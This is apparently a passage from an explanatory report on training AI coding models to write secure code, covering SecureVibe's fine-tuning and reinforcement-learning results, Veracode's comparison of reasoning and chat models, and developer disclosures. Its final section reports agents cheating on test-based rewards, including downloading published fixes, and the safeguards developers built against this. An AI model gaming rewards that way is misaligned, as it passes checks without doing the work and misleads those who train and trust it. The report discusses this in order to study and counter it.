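In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained their agents by first fine-tuning Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of planning for security, writing secure code and testing it, then applying reinforcement learning. The reward was 0.5 for working code and 1 for code that was also secure.

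On one benchmark, fine-tuning raised the share of working and secure solutions from 18.5% to 32.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 33.9%. On another, the share was 13.3% before fine-tuning, 12.7% after it and 14.0% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain on the first benchmark therefore came from fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good examples.

The researchers also looked at tasks with types of flaw that were absent from training. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

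| Tasks with new types of flaw | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, working | 16 of 78 | 24 of 78 | 26 of 78 |
| SusVibes, working and secure | 6 of 78 | 10 of 78 | 12 of 78 |
| BaxBench, working | 44 of 140 | 47 of 140 | 55 of 140 |
| BaxBench, working and secure | 15 of 140 | 19 of 140 | 25 of 140 |

The secure share rose from 38% to 46% on SusVibes and from 34% to 45% on BaxBench, so better programming doesn't explain all the gain. This suggests that some of the care carried over, but the counts are small.

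Reinforcement learning worked better on tasks where the model already succeeded more often. About 30% of its training attempts at building web applications earned the full reward, compared with 15% of its attempts at adding features to existing projects. For the harder tasks, the researchers had more success when they gave a copy of the model hints about the flaw and used it to guide the version without hints. With this method, the model securely solved 15 of the 78 SusVibes tasks.

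### Reasoning models and chat models

In Veracode's (2025) October 2025 results, the reasoning models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 passed 72% and 70% of the security tasks, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason before answering, passed 52%. The reasoning models passed roughly 14 to 16 more tasks.

Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review. It also infers that the training probably included examples related to security, because OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 includes results from hacking challenges. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses. Veracode was less cautious in its press release, where it called the gains "directly tied" to the way OpenAI trains its models to reason.

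GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat may differ in their training data and rewards as well as in whether they reason. Even if reasoning accounts for the whole difference in their results, the extra time to think could have helped without reinforcement learning making the model more inclined to take precautions. Testing one model with reasoning on and off would separate the effect of thinking time from the other differences. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, OpenAI would also have to test the model before and after that stage of training.

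Other companies' results suggest that reasoning alone isn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 also reason before answering, but scored only 59% and 55% in the same round. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that in 2026, reasoning models from all companies averaged 56% and other models 51%. This five-point gap is much smaller than the one within the GPT-5 family, and the models in the two groups also differ in ways other than reasoning.

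Reasoning probably helps more when it addresses the relevant security flaw. Wang, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were more likely to be secure when the model had planned for that flaw. The correlation was modest, at 0.29, compared with 0.47 for writing a relevant protection. Cannavale and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning isn't the only source of improvement, since GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off still did much better than GPT-4 Turbo.

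### What developers disclose

Developers appear to publish little about whether they reward models for writing secure code. OpenAI's security figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cover how well the model finds and exploits flaws, not how well it avoids them in its own code.

Two technical reports describe safeguards against cheating on test-based rewards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using another model to examine submissions that passed the tests, and giving no reward to those it classified as cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how agents downloaded published fixes, and how the developers added training examples to discourage this. These safeguards make it more likely that an agent has solved the task itself. But an agent that did so and forgot a security check wouldn't be cheating, so the safeguards would give no reason to withhold its reward.

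SecureVibe, most of whose authors work at Microsoft Research, is a more detailed account of security training from a large company. But its experiment used another company's open model, and it doesn't show how Microsoft trains the models in its own products.
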